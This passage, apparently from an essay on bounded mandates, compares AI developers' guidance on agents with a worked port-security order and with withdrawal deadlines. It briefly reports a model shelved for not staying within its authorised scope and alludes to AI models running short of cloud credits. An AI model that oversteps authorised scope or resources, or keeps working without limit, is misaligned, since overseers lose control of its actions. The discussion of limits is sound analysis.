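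Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to stay within the limits its overseers have approved and to avoid gaining unauthorised power. If Claude notices that no human seems to know a process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a question that is essentially settled, it may bring the work to an orderly close or ask for human attention. This comes close to a rule against over-verification, but it doesn't require a time limit, so a model that wrongly concludes the question is still open will have no reason to stop.

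Both documents describe what the companies intend, which training may not achieve. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its document, and in 2026 it shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A time limit is more dependable if the developer's software enforces it, by cancelling the agent's passwords at midnight, than if the agent has to remember it.

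### "Keep this port safe", rewritten

Answering Baldwin's seven questions can turn the officer's order into one she can carry out. Baldwin did not think that every discussion of security had to answer all seven in detail, but the officer must answer for herself any question the order leaves out. The table adds a budget for checking and a default for when the order expires. Its figures fit the earlier example, in which each $1 million boat halves the risk.

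| Question | Order | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | People who work in or use the port, and ships at its quays | Escorting the ships across the ocean |
| For which values? | Their lives and the port's ability to handle cargo | Treating a cut fence or lost prestige as a defeat |
| How much? | Less than a 1 in 500 chance of an attack that kills anyone or closes the port for over a day | A seventh patrol boat |
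| From what threats? | Armed attack by sea, land or drone | Spying on trade unions, chasing smugglers |
| By what means? | Guards, searches and patrols within five miles; no mines; a named officer decides on force against people | A radar post on a distant headland |
| At what cost? | $7 million, and an average cargo delay of under two hours | Opening every container |
| In what period? | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Projects that pay off only later |
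| How much checking? | $200,000 of the total, for two drills and one outside review | Reviews of the review |
| What happens on expiry? | The permanent guards and two boats stay; all other measures end unless the harbour board renews them | Continuing out of habit |

With six boats, the risk is about 0.16 per cent, which meets the standard, and $1 million remains for everything else. With five, it would be 0.31 per cent, which is too high. The officer buys six, runs her drills and pays for the review. After that, the only useful work left for her is routine daily guarding.

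Two lines can conflict. If a new enemy doubles the chance of an attack, six boats leave a risk of 0.31 per cent, which fails the standard, and a seventh would exceed the budget. An order that doesn't resolve this conflict gives her the same temptation as the AI models that ran short of cloud credits. It should specify which line takes priority. Here, she would keep to the budget, report that she can't meet the standard, and let the harbour board decide whether to pay for another boat.

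She also shouldn't be the only person who estimates the risk, since she could then justify another boat by raising her estimate, or inaction by lowering it. This is partly why the outside review exists.

The line on threats is the one most likely to fail in an emergency, because an enemy may think of something that is not on the list. The order could let her respond to an unlisted threat for 72 hours while she asks for authority, but the board might not answer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes how a recent American memo on defence against drones deals with slow officials. The memo counts delay as a risk, allows approvals for a limited time, and sends a request to the defence secretary's office if nobody answers within 30 days. Until someone answers, the request is neither granted nor refused. This last rule would suit the port if the deadline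 were measured in hours, since 30 days would be far too long during an attack.

The time limit also has a drawback. An officer who is responsible only for 2027 has little reason to build good relations with the neighbour across the strait, so a body with longer-term responsibilities, such as the foreign ministry, has to do that work.

### An enemy who can wait

A commander's strongest objection is to the third-to-last line. If the enemy knows that four of the six boats leave on 31 December, he can wait and attack in January. With two boats in his way instead of six, he is 16 times as likely to get through. He loses nothing by waiting unless the attack is worth less to him next year.

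Afghanistan is the usual example of the risk in setting a withdrawal date. In December 2009 President Obama announced that he was sending 30,000 more troops and would begin to withdraw them in July 2011, and critics said that the Taliban would simply hold out. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave within 14 months, so the Taliban knew how long they had to wait. American troops stayed a few months longer than agreed, and the Taliban took Kabul before the last of them had gone. But the United States had fought for most of twenty years without a final date and had not defeated the Taliban, and the lack of a date had allowed Washington to put off asking whether the war could be won.

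The area limit has the same weakness, since an enemy can stay six miles out and watch. The 1 in 500 standard has it too if the enemy learns which dangers the officer has decided to accept. A fixed limit is therefore a bigger drawback when an opponent can plan around it. The paperclip counter has no opponent waiting for it to stop, and any thief who might rob the bin afterwards is the owner's concern. For most jobs people give to AI agents, such as setting up a server or filing a report, a firm deadline does very little harm.

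For the port, the expiry date should apply more to the officer's extra authority than to the protection. The board can decide in October whether to renew the boats, then keep its decision secret so the enemy doesn't find out until January. It can also end the extra patrols when the danger has passed, and set a final date in case nobody declares that it has. None of this makes the port permanently safe from a patient attacker, so each year the board has to reassess the danger and decide how much protection it is still willing to pay for.
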